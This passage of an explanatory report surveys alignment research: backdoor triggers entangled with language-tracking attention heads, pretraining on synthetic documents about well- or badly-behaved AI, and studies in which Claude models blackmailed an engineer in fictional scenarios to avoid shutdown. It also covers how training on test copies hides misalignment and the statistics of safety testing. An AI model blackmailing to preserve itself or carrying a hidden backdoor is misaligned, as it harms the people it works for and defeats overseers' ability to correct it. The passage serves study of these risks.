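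A backdoor can share parts of the network with normal abilities, so a developer may not be able to cut it out cleanly. Dubiński and colleagues cite work by Lasnier and others (2026) on models with a backdoor that makes them switch languages. The trigger acted largely through attention heads that the models already used to track which language they were writing. Deleting those heads would presumably damage normal writing as well.

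### What a model learns about AI from its reading

Another approach is to change the tendency a model starts with. Pretraining text includes science fiction about murderous computers and research papers about how AI systems might deceive people. A model told that it is an AI assistant may behave like the AI systems this text describes.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by pretraining models with 6.9 billion weights on four versions of the same corpus. They left one unaltered and filtered most text about AI out of another, which removed about 9% of the data. The other two kept all the original text and added synthetic documents, equal to about 1% of the total, about AI systems behaving badly under pressure in one version and well in the other.

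They then gave the models more than 4,000 short scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned action to choose from. About two-thirds of the scenarios were similar to situations in the synthetic documents, and the rest were on topics the documents did not cover.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, topics covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 45% | 40% |
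| Most AI text filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, so the choice of data affects a disposition, but adding good examples helped far more. Tice and colleagues point out that their documents often describe an AI that considers the bad option and rejects it, whereas the filtered model had read almost nothing about such decisions. In the experiments on toxic text, too, explanations of harm did more good than deletion.

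The effect lasted through later training. After all the models had the same fine-tuning, and when instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on unaltered text. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra stories about bad AI also behaved better than the unaltered one. Developers may not need to start early, since adding the good documents only in the last 1% of pretraining worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. Scores on general tests fell by 2 to 4 percentage points.

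Picking at random would give 50% misaligned choices, so the unaltered model may have scored 45% partly because it was too weak to tell the options apart. Choosing between two written options is also very different from carrying out a task with real tools, which these models were too weak to do. The good documents did not protect models from emergent misalignment. A developer can apparently give a model better habits this way, but later training on bad examples can still override them.

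### Safety training that reaches agentic tasks

Anthropic has reported something similar in full-size models. In 2025, it found that Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios where this would save them from being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) concludes that the main cause was that safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat. The models seem to have treated agentic scenarios as the start of a dramatic story and behaved like the AI in such stories. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

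Training Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted temptations very similar to those in the test only lowered the rate of misaligned actions from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more data to about 1%. Training on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice worked as well as the largest of these datasets, with 1/28 as much text.

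The advice conversations also improved behaviour in other situations more than training on close copies of the test, which lowered the test score but did little else. Anthropic had used such copies to train Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the newer methods. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on the test makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

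Training models on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about admirable AI characters, cut the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%. The benefit persisted through later reinforcement learning. Adding tool descriptions to chat-based training also helped, even though the model never needed to use the tools.

### When suppression would be enough

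Some of these methods may leave a bad tendency in the model's weights. A developer could argue that this does not matter if the tendency never shows in any situation the model actually encounters. Employers similarly accept accountants who are capable of embezzling, as long as they don't do it.

This is a reasonable standard, and for a tendency it may be the only workable one, but it is hard to prove that a model meets it. If a model misbehaves at rate m, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n independent tests is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the rule of thumb that, after n clean tests, a developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. With 3,000 clean tests, the limit is 0.1%. If customers then run 10 million similar tasks, there could still be up to 10,000 failures.

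More tests can lower the limit, but only for situations like the ones tested. The model that was asked to format its answers as code gave misaligned ones 0.41% of the time. A tester who asked it 800 questions in that format would have about a 4% chance of seeing no misaligned answers, assuming the answers were independent. A tester who never thought of the format could ask many thousands of ordinary questions and find almost nothing. Dubiński and colleagues doubt that anyone who had not seen the bad training data would guess the right cue.

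Good evidence would therefore need more than a low score. The test situations should come from real use, including long tasks with tools, and the developer should keep some of them out of training. The developer would also have to repeat the tests when customers start using the model for something new, since the shares p(s) change even if the weights do not. It would also help to know why a fix works. Kutasov and colleagues could explain the blackmail as a gap in training, which gave them some reason to expect broader training to help elsewhere, but they admit they do not fully understand why their best methods work.

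Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview draws on evidence like this, including how people use the model, how earlier models behaved, what monitoring found during training, and whether the model can keep secrets or reason in ways that observers cannot read. It also discusses the risk that training has contaminated the tests. This evidence is more convincing than test scores alone, but it still depends on the developer having thought of the right situations. Kutasov and colleagues say that Anthropic's methods cannot yet rule out scenarios in which Claude would take catastrophic action on its own.

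How much remaining doubt is acceptable depends on what the model can do. In May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues judged that models were not yet capable enough for failures such as blackmail to be catastrophic. A failure rate that is tolerable in a chatbot may be far too high in an agent that can break into other companies' servers.

It also depends on who controls the weights, since the developer of a closed model can retrain it when a new kind of failure appears. People who download an open model will use it in situations its developer never considered, and many will fine-tune it. The insecure-code experiments suggest that some of them could make it misaligned without meaning to.
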